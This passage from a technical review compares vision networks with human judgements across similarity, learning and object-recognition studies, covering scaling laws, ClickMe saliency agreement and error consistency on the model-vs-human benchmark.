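The ten image-text models and ViT-G/14 all scored between about 60% and 61% after fitting, although the image-text models' training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubted that more data alone would close the remaining gap to 67.2%. A statistical model called VICE, which describes each object by 45 numbers fitted directly to people's choices, reached about 64%. VICE cannot process new photographs, but its score shows that a fairly simple description of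 the objects can predict people's choices better than any of the networks did.

VICE also helped show which concepts the networks missed. The researchers kept only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly and sorted them by the concept that best explained people's choice of pair. Networks did well with food and animals but poorly with sports equipment and objects associated with royalty, especially when trained only on ImageNet. A crown and a throne look nothing alike, so people who pair them probably rely on knowing what they are for. Image-text models and ViT-G/14 did much better on these concepts. But before fitting, some image-text models were among the worst at grouping vehicles, and the best ImageNet network beat ViT-G/14 on tools and paper.

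On triplets where VICE indicated that people were nearly unanimous, ImageNet-trained networks gave a different answer from people 10% to 30% of the time, while the image-text models and ViT-G/14 almost never did. CLIP's low zero-shot score therefore came mostly from triplets where people agreed less.

A later paper, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, measured how often the dimensions of each of 162 models recurred in the others. Models with more of these shared dimensions predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. But among the 101 models with an ImageNet score, accuracy had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how widely a model's dimensions were shared. These results support the convergence argument's claim that what networks have in common resembles what people use, but undermine its claim that networks become more alike as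 they perform better.

### When better classifiers do worse

In another kind of experiment, a person sees a small patch of a photograph and two altered versions of it, and picks the version closer to the original. One version might be blurred and the other might have odd colours. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) used a collection of these judgements called BAPPS.

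To get a network's choice, the researchers passed all three patches through it. At several layers, they compared the numbers for the original with those for each altered patch, position by position, and added up the squared differences. The network's choice was the altered patch with the smaller total. If four out of five people had chosen one patch, the network scored 0.8 on that trial for choosing it too and 0.2 for choosing the other. Its perceptual score is its average across trials, multiplied by 100.

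These scores fall within a narrow range. An untrained network scores 64.3, AlexNet scores 68.9, and the highest possible score is 73.9 because people disagree with each other. A difference of two points is therefore about a fifth of the gap between an untrained network and the highest possible score.

Kumar and colleagues evaluated 722 networks trained on ImageNet images shrunk to match the patches. The perceptual score rose with accuracy at first, peaked among networks that named 20% to 40% of the images correctly, and then fell. The six-layer ResNet-6 scored 69.1, while the much more accurate EfficientNet-B5 scored 67.2. Beyond the peak, the correlation between accuracy and perceptual score was −0.84 across standard networks of different designs and depths. ResNet-3 and ResNet-200 had similar perceptual scores, although their accuracies differed by 45 percentage points.

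The researchers then changed one training setting or design feature at a time:

| What they changed | What happened to the perceptual score |
|---|---|
| Depth | ResNets peaked at six layers and Vision Transformers at two blocks, far fewer than usual |
| Width (numbers per layer) | Most networks peaked at a quarter of their usual width or less |
| Training time | The larger ResNets peaked within the first few passes through the images, and Vision Transformers after about 60 |
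| Weight decay, a penalty on large weights | The usual setting gave most networks their best accuracy but their worst perceptual score |
| Dropout, which switches off random units in training | More dropout lowered both accuracy and perceptual score |
| Label smoothing | Accuracy changed little, and the perceptual scores of the larger ResNets fell |

A single network's perceptual score can fall as its accuracy improves during training. ResNet-200 scored 69.5 early in training but 67.6 by the end. The ResNets' perceptual scores dropped at the points in training where their accuracy jumped. A ResNet-6 that stopped training early scored 70.2 when the researchers compared averages over the whole patch instead of individual positions. This matched the best score in earlier work, from an AlexNet trained directly on people's judgements of such patches.

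### Why did the weaker networks do well?

Kumar and colleagues tested several explanations, and none accounted for the whole effect. Comparing averages over the whole patch raised the scores, but the scores still rose and then fell as accuracy increased. Deeper ResNets did worse even when the researchers used only each network's best layer. Removing the shortcuts that carry information past some layers of a ResNet did not change the pattern.

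There was only weak evidence that accurate classifiers learn to ignore blur and noise, which don't change what an object is. While ResNet-200's perceptual score fell during training, the average gap between its distances to the nearer and farther patches stayed fairly constant, so the network had not simply become less sensitive to the distortions. It may have weighted them differently from people, but the experiments did not establish this.

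Part of the decline came from how similarity was read out from the networks. When the researchers fitted a linear layer to people's judgements, ResNet-6's lead over ResNet-200 shrank from 1.5 points to 0.8. The remaining gap means that this layer could not fully correct the deeper network's representation.

### Two kinds of similarity

The two studies measure different kinds of similarity. In BAPPS, all three patches show the same content, so people cannot judge similarity by identifying the object. In THINGS, the three photographs show different kinds of object, and people often choose by what the objects are or what they are for, so a slight blur would rarely change their choice.

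Training on labels need not affect a network's judgements of small distortions and of different objects in the same way. It rewards the network for giving a sharp and a blurred photo of a dog the same label, but not for weighing blur against a change of colour as people do. It also rewards telling a beagle from a terrier, but not placing both closer to a cat than to a lorry. A network can therefore get better at naming breeds while its judgements of small distortions become less like people's and its broad grouping of objects changes little.

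Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for newer models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They describe models' agreement with people as uniformly high on fine-grained similarity, such as how alike two butterfly species are, and consistently lower on broad similarity. Their fine-grained tests don't use BAPPS patches, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that newer models have more room to improve on broad similarity.

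### Eight categories instead of a thousand

Broader labels might improve the broad arrangement more than labels for individual breeds do. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks from scratch on the ImageNet photographs but replaced the 1,000 categories with between 2 and 64.

To make the new labels, the researchers found the direction along which an existing network's representations of the photographs varied most, and divided the photographs into two groups at the median. Dividing them again along the next two directions gave eight groups, each with around 100,000 to 200,000 photographs when the labels came from CLIP. The new networks received only the group labels, not CLIP's representations.

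Mehta and Bonner compared each network's similarities with those from a 66-number description of each object, fitted to the THINGS judgements. Networks trained on eight categories matched people better than otherwise identical networks trained on 1,000. This held for four architectures. A network trained on eight categories from CLIP also matched people better than CLIP and DINOv3, a large self-supervised model, though the researchers did not test whether this lead was statistically significant. Networks trained with coarse labels on 10,000 photographs matched people better than a 1,000-category network trained on about a million.

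Eight categories that did not come from another network also beat the original 1,000, although they did slightly worse than the categories from CLIP. They were based on whether things were natural or artificial, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. With labels from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, a smaller set of categories beat the original 1,000 only if it had at least ten.

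Accuracy again did not explain how well networks matched people's similarity judgments. Networks trained on labels from different sources varied widely in how accurately they learned their categories, but matched people about equally well. A network that has learned only eight categories also cannot identify specific ones such as beagles, so by ImageNet's standard it is a much worse classifier than the network it beat at matching people.

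The measure may favour coarse training, though. Mehta and Bonner used a rank correlation over about 1.1 million pairs of objects, which mostly rewards separating broad categories. When they checked each object separately, the eight-category network did better for 82% of objects. But this check compared each object with all the others, so broad divisions still dominated it. Coarse labels therefore improve the overall arrangement of objects, but it is unclear whether they improve distinctions within a category.

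### Similarity that depends on context

All these comparisons give two images a fixed similarity, but people's judgements of similarity depend on context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart can be grouped with the canoe because both are vehicles, or with the dog because both images show an animal. When a picture of a deer provided the context, people chose the canoe as the odd one out.

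In the section on measurement, changing the third object changed the answer, but each pair's similarity stayed the same. Born and colleagues let the similarity itself change:

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the representations of two images after a fitted transformation, and A_c is a table of weights computed from the context image, c. If A_c had ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the formula would give the ordinary inner product. When the context image shows a deer, the weights can emphasise features shared by animals. The method reads similarity from the network more flexibly without changing the network.

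The human data came from an experiment in which people saw one image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. The researchers grouped the two chosen images with one unchosen image and used the central image as context. For SigLIP, an image-text model, accuracy rose from 47% with the original representation to 58% with a fixed transformation and 68% with context. Across six models, including versions already fine-tuned on human similarity data, context raised accuracy by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points over a fixed transformation.

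Some of this gain is unsurprising, because people had to compare every image with the central one, and a model without the central image lacked part of what they were given. The triplets also assume that two images chosen as similar to the central image are more similar to each other than to the rejected one, which need not be true. Even so, the result suggests that some of the mismatch in earlier studies came from using fixed similarities, and that a better classifier would not have removed it.

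### Current multimodal models

The evidence on recent multimodal models, which process both images and text, is thinner. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% in Athreya and Malladi's odd-one-out test, only slightly above the 53.9% that ViT-G/14 had reached several years earlier on the harder task of predicting individual people's choices. With 500 triplets, GPT-5.5's score has a margin of error of about four points, so there is no clear sign of progress, even though GPT-5.5 can do a much wider range of tasks. The two scores also do not compare the models' representations on equal terms, because GPT-5.5 had to give an answer, whereas the researchers read ViT-G/14's choice directly from its representation.

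*Aligned Machine* (2026) tested multimodal embedding models, which turn images and text into comparable lists of numbers. The models agreed with people 58.5% to 63.5% of the time when comparing images with images, and 51.5% to 56.1% when comparing images with text. The image test had only 100 comparisons, so its margin of error could be as large as ten points, which is too wide to tell whether the better models were also more human-like. Models do seem able to agree more closely with people and still score well on benchmarks. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) improved multimodal models' match to human similarity judgements while keeping their performance on standard tests competitive.

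## Do better representations predict how people learn from examples?

Similarity judgements test only one use of a representation. People also use what they see to learn. For example, someone who has tasted a few kinds of berry can guess whether a new kind will be sweet. Demircan and colleagues tested which representations best predict people's choices as they learn a hidden rule from examples. In these tasks, unlike in most of the similarity studies, representations that supported better performance also predicted people's choices better.

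### Two tasks with a hidden rule

The category task was the dinosaur experiment from the section on measurement. Each of 91 people divided 120 photographs of objects between two dinosaurs, Julty and Folty, who never liked the same gifts. After each choice, the screen showed whether it was correct. For each person, the correct choice depended on one feature, either how metallic, how food-related or how animal-related the object was. In the metallic version, one dinosaur wanted the more metallic half of the objects and the other wanted the rest.

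In the reward task, 82 people saw two photographs on each of 60 trials and chose the one they thought was worth more. They then saw both rewards, which ranged from 0 to 100 and depended on the same three features.

Every trial used new photographs, so people could not succeed by memorising answers. The photographs came from the THINGS database. Each object in it is described by 49 numbers, fitted to other people's odd-one-out choices, and the rules were based on these numbers. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50%, which removed 7 of the 98 people recruited for the first task and 17 of the 99 recruited for the second. The rest beat chance within a few trials. In the category task, the researchers' statistical model implies that a typical participant was right about three-quarters of the time.

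### From representation to predicted choice

Suppose a person is about to judge the 41st photograph. The researchers take a network's representations of the first 40 and fit a simple learner to them and their correct answers. For the category task, the learner is a logistic regression, which gives the probability that a photograph with representation x belongs to the first dinosaur:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · x))

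Here β is a list of weights, one for each number in the representation. The researchers choose weights that give high probabilities to the 40 correct answers, with a penalty on large weights. The learner then estimates p for the 41st photograph. After that trial, the researchers refit the learner with one more example. In the reward task, a similar linear model estimates the reward of each of the two photographs, and the difference between the estimates predicts the choice.

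A second regression then connects the learner's estimates to people's choices:

log-odds of the choice = (b + bᵢ) × z

where z is the learner's rescaled estimate, b is a slope shared by everyone, and bᵢ is an adjustment for person i. People with a low total slope follow the learner's estimates loosely, and people with a high one follow them closely. The researchers scored the predictions with McFadden's R², on which random guessing scores 0.

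The procedure can do little to compensate for a poor representation, because the second regression changes only how strongly choices follow the estimates. A representation scores well if a simple learner using it tends to be confident, unsure or wrong on the same trials as people.

### CLIP models came first

All but one of the 86 representations predicted people better than chance. CLIP models took the top seven places in the category task and the top six in the reward task. In the category task, 16 representations predicted people better than the 49 features used to generate the rules, and 14 of these were image-text models. In the reward task, seven representations did so, including six CLIP models.

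The table gives R² for some of the models, calculated from the negative log-likelihoods that Demircan and colleagues published. Task accuracy is how often the simple learner was right, averaged over both tasks.

| Representation | Task accuracy | Fit to people, category task | Fit to people, reward task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| CLIP RN50x4 | 71% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| The 49 features behind the rules | 78% | 0.08 | 0.11 |
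| ada-002, a language model | 71% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-18 | 65% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G | 65% | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Even the best fit is modest. Its R² of 0.13 means that the model assigned people's responses a typical probability of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Without a noise ceiling, it is hard to tell how much better any model could have done.

CLIP may predict people better than the features behind the rules because those features came from quick similarity judgements, which Demircan and colleagues suggest call for less detailed thought than the learning tasks do. People and all the CLIP models also made the same wrong choice on some trials. The result depends partly on the learner, though. The 49 features predicted people better than CLIP did when the learner first reduced each representation to its main directions of variation. When each representation gets the learner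 that suits it best, CLIP ViT-L/14 still leads, by 0.13 to 0.09 in the category task and 0.15 to 0.13 in the reward task.

### What went with a better fit

Demircan and colleagues compared the fit with several properties of the models. Class separation measures how tightly a network groups photographs of the same kind of object:

class separation = 1 − (average distance within a kind) / (average distance overall)

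Similarity to the task features measures how closely the network's arrangement of the photographs matches their arrangement under the 49 features, on a scale from 0 to 1. Intrinsic dimensionality is roughly the number of independent ways a representation varies from image to image.

The first two columns of numbers give the correlations the study reports, pooled over both tasks. The last column gives an estimate of each property's correlation with fit among models of equal task accuracy.

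| Property | Correlation with fit to people | Correlation with task accuracy | With accuracy held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 0.73 | | |
| Similarity to the task features | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Number of training images | 0.52 | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| Number of parameters (weights) | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Class separation | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Intrinsic dimensionality | −0.32 | −0.46 | 0.03 |

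The last column uses the standard formula for a partial correlation. If r_fx is the correlation between fit and a property, r_fa the correlation between fit and accuracy, and r_xa the correlation between the property and accuracy, then

partial correlation = (r_fx − r_fa × r_xa) / √[(1 − r_fa²)(1 − r_xa²)]

For training images, the numerator is 0.52 − 0.73 × 0.73, or about −0.01, so almost no correlation remains. These estimates are rough because the study included language models in some of the correlations but not others.

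Task accuracy thus had the strongest relation with fit, and it accounts for most of the other relations. Part of its relation with fit comes from chance agreement. If people are right 75% of the time, chance agreement rises from 55% to 61% as the learner's accuracy rises from 60% to 72%. A more accurate learner therefore predicts people better even if it makes none of their characteristic mistakes.

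But a learner's accuracy does not fully explain how well it predicts people. The language model ada-002 received only each object's name, in the phrase "A photo of [name]". A learner using it was right as often as one using CLIP RN50x4, but it predicted people about half as well in the category task and a third as well in the reward task. The 49 features gave the most accurate learner in the table but predicted people less well than either CLIP model did.

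### The same images, different training

CLIP models ranked first, but they had trained on far more images than most of the others, between 400 million and 2 billion. To separate the effect of the training method from that of the amount of data, Demircan and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on the same 15 million images. One group used CLIP's method, another used SimCLR, which ignores the captions, and the third combined the two. Each group had models of three sizes.

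| Size | Training | Average fit to people | Task accuracy | Class separation | Similarity to task features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | SimCLR | 0.039 | 66% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Small | CLIP | 0.059 | 67% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Small | Both | 0.076 | 69% | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Base | SimCLR | 0.075 | 67% | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Base | CLIP | 0.086 | 69% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Base | Both | 0.089 | 70% | 0.44 | 0.51 |
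| Large | SimCLR | 0.060 | 68% | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Large | CLIP | 0.073 | 69% | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Large | Both | 0.094 | 70% | 0.44 | 0.48 |

At every size, the CLIP method fitted human behaviour better than SimCLR, and combining the two fitted it best. So CLIP's lead in the main comparison did not come only from training on more images.

This result seems to conflict with some of the correlations. Across all the models, those with higher class separation and greater similarity to the task features tended to fit people better. Here, the CLIP-trained models fitted people better than the SimCLR ones but scored lower on both properties. They also had higher intrinsic dimensionality, which had correlated with a worse fit. If greater class separation caused a better fit, the SimCLR models should have fitted people better, unless something else about caption training outweighed its effect. Only task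 accuracy ranked the three methods in the same order as fit.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. Demircan and colleagues point out that an image with a caption may carry more information than two altered copies of the image, so the CLIP models may have had richer data even though the photographs were the same.

### Do more data or larger models cause a better fit?

Ideally, researchers would find out what causes a better fit by training networks that differ in only one respect, as Mehta and Bonner did when they varied only the number of categories. Demircan and colleagues note that training every combination of design, size, method and data would take too much computing power. But some of the 86 models form pairs that come close to such an experiment.

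One pair of models suggests that more data helps. CLIP ViT-B/16 and the base CLIP model in the table above have the same number of parameters and used the same training method, but the first was trained on 400 million images and the second on 15 million. The first had an average fit of 0.137, compared with 0.086 for the second, and the learner using it was also more accurate (72% against 69%). This is consistent with the partial correlation of about zero for training images, because controlling for accuracy would hide the benefit of more data if that benefit comes from making the representation more useful for the task.

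Which images a model trains on also seems to matter. OpenCLIP ViT-L is an independent version of CLIP ViT-L/14. It has the same number of parameters and was also trained on 400 million image-text pairs, but from a different collection. Its learner was equally accurate, but its average fit was 0.102, compared with 0.143 for the original. The gap is almost as large as the one between training on 15 million and 400 million images, though differences in how the two teams ran the training could account for some of it.

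The evidence that size itself helps is weaker. Among the models trained on 15 million images, all three methods did better at base size than at small size, but two of them did worse at large size than at base size. ResNets trained on ImageNet had an average fit of 0.072 with 18 layers and 0.045 with 152. In ConvNeXt, another family of ImageNet classifiers, the fit rose steadily from 0.054 to 0.073 as the number of parameters grew sevenfold. DINOv2 ViT-G is almost a hundred times larger than ResNet-18 and was trained on about a hundred times as many images, but it predicted people less well.

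### Why size seemed to matter here but not for similarity

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a network's size had essentially no effect on how well it matched people's odd-one-out choices. Demircan and colleagues suggest that size mattered in their study because learning a rule requires more of a representation than judging similarity does.

A more specific explanation concerns the readout. If a network represents that a spoon is metallic but gives that property little weight, the property hardly affects a zero-shot similarity score. A learner that receives feedback can increase the weight. Larger networks may represent more of these properties, which would help them more in a learning task than in a zero-shot one. As this explanation predicts, the fit to learning correlated better with fitted odd-one-out accuracy (0.61) than with zero-shot accuracy (0.54), but the difference is small.

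The contrast between the two studies may also be smaller than it looks. The correlation of 0.48 pools models that differ in training method and data as well as size, and larger models tended to have trained on more images (a correlation of 0.59). The parameter counts for CLIP models also include the part that reads captions, which isn't used to process photographs. CLIP RN50 therefore counts as four times the size of an ordinary ResNet-50, although much of the difference is in the caption-reading part. Because CLIP models fitted people best, including that part makes size look more important than it was.

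### Agreement about pixels

A good fit in the learning tasks did not guarantee a good fit to other human judgements. Fit in the learning tasks correlated at 0.35 with fit to part of the similarity ratings from Peterson and his co-authors. It correlated at only 0.07 with agreement with people about which of two images is closer to a third, in a test of finer visual similarity. The higher correlations with odd-one-out accuracy are less surprising, because the odd-one-out judgements used the same photographs as the learning tasks and supplied the features behind those tasks' rules.

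Classifiers that relied on the same pixels as people tended to be worse at predicting how people learned. The correlation was −0.48 when agreement about pixels was measured with ClickMe, a collection of human judgements about which parts of a picture matter for recognising it. Demircan and colleagues suggest that agreement about pixels and agreement about the meaning of whole images "might be at odds".

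One reason could be that the two tests reward different things. The ClickMe comparison is based on which pixels most affect a network's score for a particular category, so it might reward a network for relying on a beagle's ears. In the learning tasks, it is more useful for the network to represent what beagles and goldfish share as animals. A network can use the right parts of an image to tell breeds apart without representing objects in a way that makes a rule about animals easy to learn.

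This correlation doesn't establish that improving one kind of agreement reduces the other. The method requires a network that outputs ImageNet categories, so the correlation covers only supervised classifiers and leaves out the CLIP models, which predicted learning best. Other differences among the classifiers, such as their design, could also explain it.

### Training a network to learn quickly

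Further training on human judgements did not consistently improve models' fit in these tasks. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, tried meta-learning, which uses no human data. They reasoned that people's representations have to support new tasks as they arise, whereas most networks are trained for one fixed goal. Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones from a few examples.

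The researchers made 7,251 training tasks with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. In a CLIP model, it found features that respond to things such as small animals or fabric items. For each task, a network had to predict whether one of these features was active for an image, and how strongly.

A small sequence model was trained to infer the current task from a series of up to 120 images, given the correct result for each previous image. Its inputs were representations from one of four existing networks (SigLIP2, CLIP, DINOv3 or MAE), which stayed fixed during training. A table of trainable weights adjusted each representation before it reached the sequence model. After training, the sequence model was discarded and the reweighted representation was kept.

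This reweighting can help a simple learner even though it adds no information. The penalty on large weights makes the learner slow to use features with small values. If the reweighting enlarges the features that useful rules depend on, the learner needs fewer examples to find those rules.

The new representations predicted people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS better than the originals did for all four networks. They also did better in the category task, using the same 91 people's choices as before. In the reward task, they did better for DINOv3 and MAE, but there was no meaningful difference for SigLIP2 and CLIP. The estimated probability that one representation was the better model for more of the participants was at least 0.99 for DINOv3 and MAE, but 0.55 for SigLIP2 and 0.51 for CLIP.

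The researchers trained a comparison model on the same tasks to check whether the benefit came from learning to learn or only from seeing so many tasks. This model had a separate output for each task, so it never had to work out which task it was facing. The meta-learned representations predicted people better in most comparisons. In the reward task, however, the comparison model was competitive for SigLIP2 and MAE, and meta-learning clearly beat both the original representation and the comparison model only for DINOv3.

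The kind of task also seemed to matter. Tasks built from CLIP's raw internal numbers, or from simpler features such as textures, mostly produced a worse fit to behaviour. Demircan and colleagues conclude that the tasks need to involve separate, high-level concepts. But these two sets had only 768 and 499 tasks, respectively, against 7,251 in the main experiment, so the number of tasks may explain part of the difference. In brain scans of three people, meta-learning improved predictions of activity in high-level visual areas, but the kind of task made no consistent difference.

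Because the tasks came from CLIP, the training may also have passed some of CLIP's knowledge to the other networks. That would fit the reward results, where the two networks trained without captions improved and the two trained with captions did not. But it can't be the full explanation, because the comparison model learned from the same CLIP-derived tasks and usually predicted people less well.

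## Do more accurate image classifiers make the mistakes people make?

In the learning tasks, representations that led to more correct choices also predicted people's choices better. Image classifiers have a different task, naming what a photograph shows, and two recent studies of them reached opposite conclusions. One found that networks' confusions become steadily more like people's with more training. The other found that, as accuracy rises past a certain point, networks and people rely on increasingly different parts of the picture.

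### A curve that keeps rising

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 networks from scratch, which let them vary network size and the amount of training data separately. The designs ranged from AlexNet to recent Vision Transformers, and the main training sets ranged from one photograph per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet. The researchers also trained one small design, ResNet-18, on photographs from other collections, the largest of which has about 13.5 million.

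To measure behaviour, the researchers fitted a logistic classifier to each network's representations of 2,160 labelled images and used it to name the objects in 240 others. They then correlated each network's confusions with responses from an earlier study of people and monkeys. A network scores well if it tends to make the same mistakes, such as taking a particular dog for a bear but never for a boat. They also used each network to predict recordings from four visual areas in monkeys. They divided every score by the highest possible score, so 1 is a perfect fit.

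Two curves summarise the results:

behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

neurons: S = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

S is the fit, and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, in units of 10¹³. As C grows, the last term of each formula shrinks towards zero, so the behavioural fit approaches 1 and the neural fit approaches 0.48. The table gives values calculated from the formulas.

| Operations in training | Behavioural fit | Neural fit |
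|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 10²³ | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 10³² | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The behavioural curve keeps rising, but very slowly. With an exponent of 0.06, halving the distance to a perfect fit takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much computation. A fit of 0.9 requires C^0.06 to equal 14, which gives about 10³² operations, far more than any training run to date has used.

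That figure is also very sensitive to rounding. An exponent published as 0.06 could be anything from 0.055 to 0.065, and 1.4 anything from 1.35 to 1.45, so the figure could be anywhere from about 10³⁰ to 10³⁴ operations. The limit of 1 is uncertain too, because we can't tell from networks that score far below it whether the curve would level off at 0.9 instead. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their formulas may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

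Within the tested range, behavioural fit closely tracked accuracy on ImageNet and EcoSet. It also kept rising when the researchers trained ResNets with SimCLR instead of labels. Adding data helped more than enlarging the network. The researchers estimate that, with ten times the computing power, the best average fit to brain and behaviour would come from using about five times as many images and a network twice as large. The kind of image also mattered, since training on handwritten digits barely improved the fit.

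However, a strong correlation is easier to get in this study than in most because many of the networks were very poor classifiers. A network trained on one photograph per category has hardly learned what a dog looks like, so it is unlikely to confuse dogs with bears as people do. The correlation therefore mainly shows that networks make more human-like mistakes as they improve from very poor classifiers to competent ones.

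### Which parts of the picture matter

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares the parts of a photograph that people and networks use to recognise an object. The human data came from ClickMe, a game in which players highlight the parts that would help a virtual student name the object. Different players' highlights agreed closely, and the highlighted parts were more useful to people for recognising objects than the parts that simply stand out. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the highlights mostly cover the object rather than its surroundings, especially its front or face.

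To make a similar map for a network, the researchers calculated how much a small change to each pixel would alter the network's decision, and smoothed the result. They then correlated this map with the human map for each photograph. Agreement rose with accuracy up to a version of ResNet-50 trained on images altered slightly to make it fail (adversarial training), whose maps accounted for about half of the variation in the human maps. Among more accurate networks, agreement fell steeply. Some of these networks relied on backgrounds, or even on watermarks.

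The same reversal appeared in two sets of recordings from monkeys. In one set, more accurate networks predicted the neurons' responses better up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet and worse beyond that. Linsley and his co-authors also tested several hundred networks on a version of ImageNet that accepts more than one correct label per photograph. Of these networks, 111 matched human accuracy and four surpassed it. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

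The researchers suggest that larger networks trained on more data find strategies that biological vision can't easily use. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the decline itself. Training data and methods helped explain differences in how well the less accurate networks agreed with the ClickMe maps, but they didn't explain the differences among the more accurate ones.

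The measure could account for some of the decline. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to tiny changes in scattered pixels, which may make its map less noisy whatever the network relies on. *Sparks of Explainability* partly addresses this concern. It compared maps reduced in resolution by a factor of 16 and still found the trade-off between accuracy and agreement, so smoothing alone does not remove it.

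The human maps from ClickMe may not show all the evidence people rely on, because players highlight what they think would help a student and may leave out cues they use without noticing, such as the sea around a boat. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which uses ClickMe to test newer networks, nonetheless treats the highlights as a direct measure of that evidence.

### How far the two findings conflict

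The studies measure different things. If a person mistakes a distant sheep for a goat because of its outline, and a network makes the same mistake because of the rocky hillside, the shared mistake raises the network's score in Gokce and Schrimpf's study. But a map of the image regions the network relied on would look nothing like the person's.

Linsley and colleagues do not dispute that networks' answers have become more human-like, and they cite earlier experiments in which more accurate networks agreed more with people's naming decisions, including their pattern of errors. Of the three declines they report, two concern neurons and only the one on ClickMe concerns behaviour. Demircan and colleagues' results suggest that agreement about which pixels matter is a separate matter, since the classifiers that agreed more with ClickMe tended to predict people's learning worse.

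Results from adversarial training also suggest that the measures differ. The network that agreed best with the ClickMe maps was adversarially trained, but when Gokce and Schrimpf applied this training to their own networks, the fit to brain and behaviour improved only along the existing curve.

The studies also tested different ranges of networks. Gokce and Schrimpf trained their own networks mainly on ImageNet and EcoSet, which each have about 1.5 million photographs or fewer, and many of these networks were much worse than people at naming objects. Linsley and his co-authors included networks with far more training data, and the decline they found begins only among the stronger networks. This difference cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because Gokce and Schrimpf also tested 94 existing models, including CLIP and DINOv2, and those with the most training again fit human behaviour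 better.

The disagreement about neurons is harder to settle. Gokce and Schrimpf found that the fit levels off, whereas Linsley and colleagues found that it falls. Part of the difference may come from the formula Gokce and Schrimpf used, which can describe a rise to a plateau but not a rise followed by a fall. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf fitted similar curves to eight sets of brain recordings and again found a plateau. Models they had left out of the fitting, including some larger ones, followed the same curves, which favours a plateau over a steep fall in those recordings.

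Most of the apparent conflict about behaviour thus comes from the studies using different measures. More accurate networks can confuse images in more human-like ways while relying on less human-like parts of the picture. But Gokce and Schrimpf's test has only 240 images, and their study does not separately analyse networks that are more accurate than people.

### Blurring the picture

Much of the evidence about networks near or above human accuracy comes from model-vs-human, a benchmark introduced by *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). People see an altered photograph for a fifth of a second, then a pattern of noise meant to limit further processing of the image. They choose one of 16 categories, such as bear, bottle or clock, and the networks choose from the same list.

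The benchmark reports three scores: accuracy on the altered pictures, error consistency (kappa) and shape bias. The test for shape bias uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a car covered in dog fur. Shape bias is the share of answers that name the object with that shape, counting only answers that name one of the two objects. For people it is 0.96.

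Imagen, a Google model that generates pictures, had set the record for error consistency at 0.31. The researchers who reported this thought learning to generate images might have made it more human-like. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail and could be a simpler explanation. They took OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an ordinary image-text model, and removed fine detail from the pictures it was given, without retraining it.

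| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% | 0.96 |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | 0.26 | 80% | 0.87 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% | 0.99 |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 78% | 0.60 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 75% | 0.91 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% | 0.96 |

Blurring raised the model's error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37 and cut its accuracy by six points, to the human level. A filter fitted to maximise error consistency did only slightly better, at 0.38, even though the researchers fitted and tested it on the same pictures. Blurring also helped almost all the other networks they tried.

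This is probably because people didn't see the fine detail either. The lens of the eye blurs an image slightly, and the first stages of visual processing lose more detail when the image appears only briefly. Wolff and his co-authors built a filter from earlier measurements of how well people see stripes of different widths. With this filter, error consistency reached 0.365, nearly the same as with the best blur. So part of the mismatch between networks and people came from giving the network a sharper image than people saw.

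Lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the improvement. Removing the pictures' coarse structure while keeping the fine detail also made the model less accurate, but its error consistency was low. Too much blur also reduced error consistency.

### What arithmetic rules out

Once a model is more accurate than people, each further gain in accuracy lowers the highest error consistency it could have with them, down to zero for a perfect model. Wolff and his co-authors calculated this limit on the model-vs-human benchmark by searching for the set of right and wrong answers with the highest error consistency. For a given number of correct answers, the best choice is to be right on the pictures that most people got right, with a small adjustment for differences between observers. They repeated the search for every possible number of correct answers in every condition of the benchmark.

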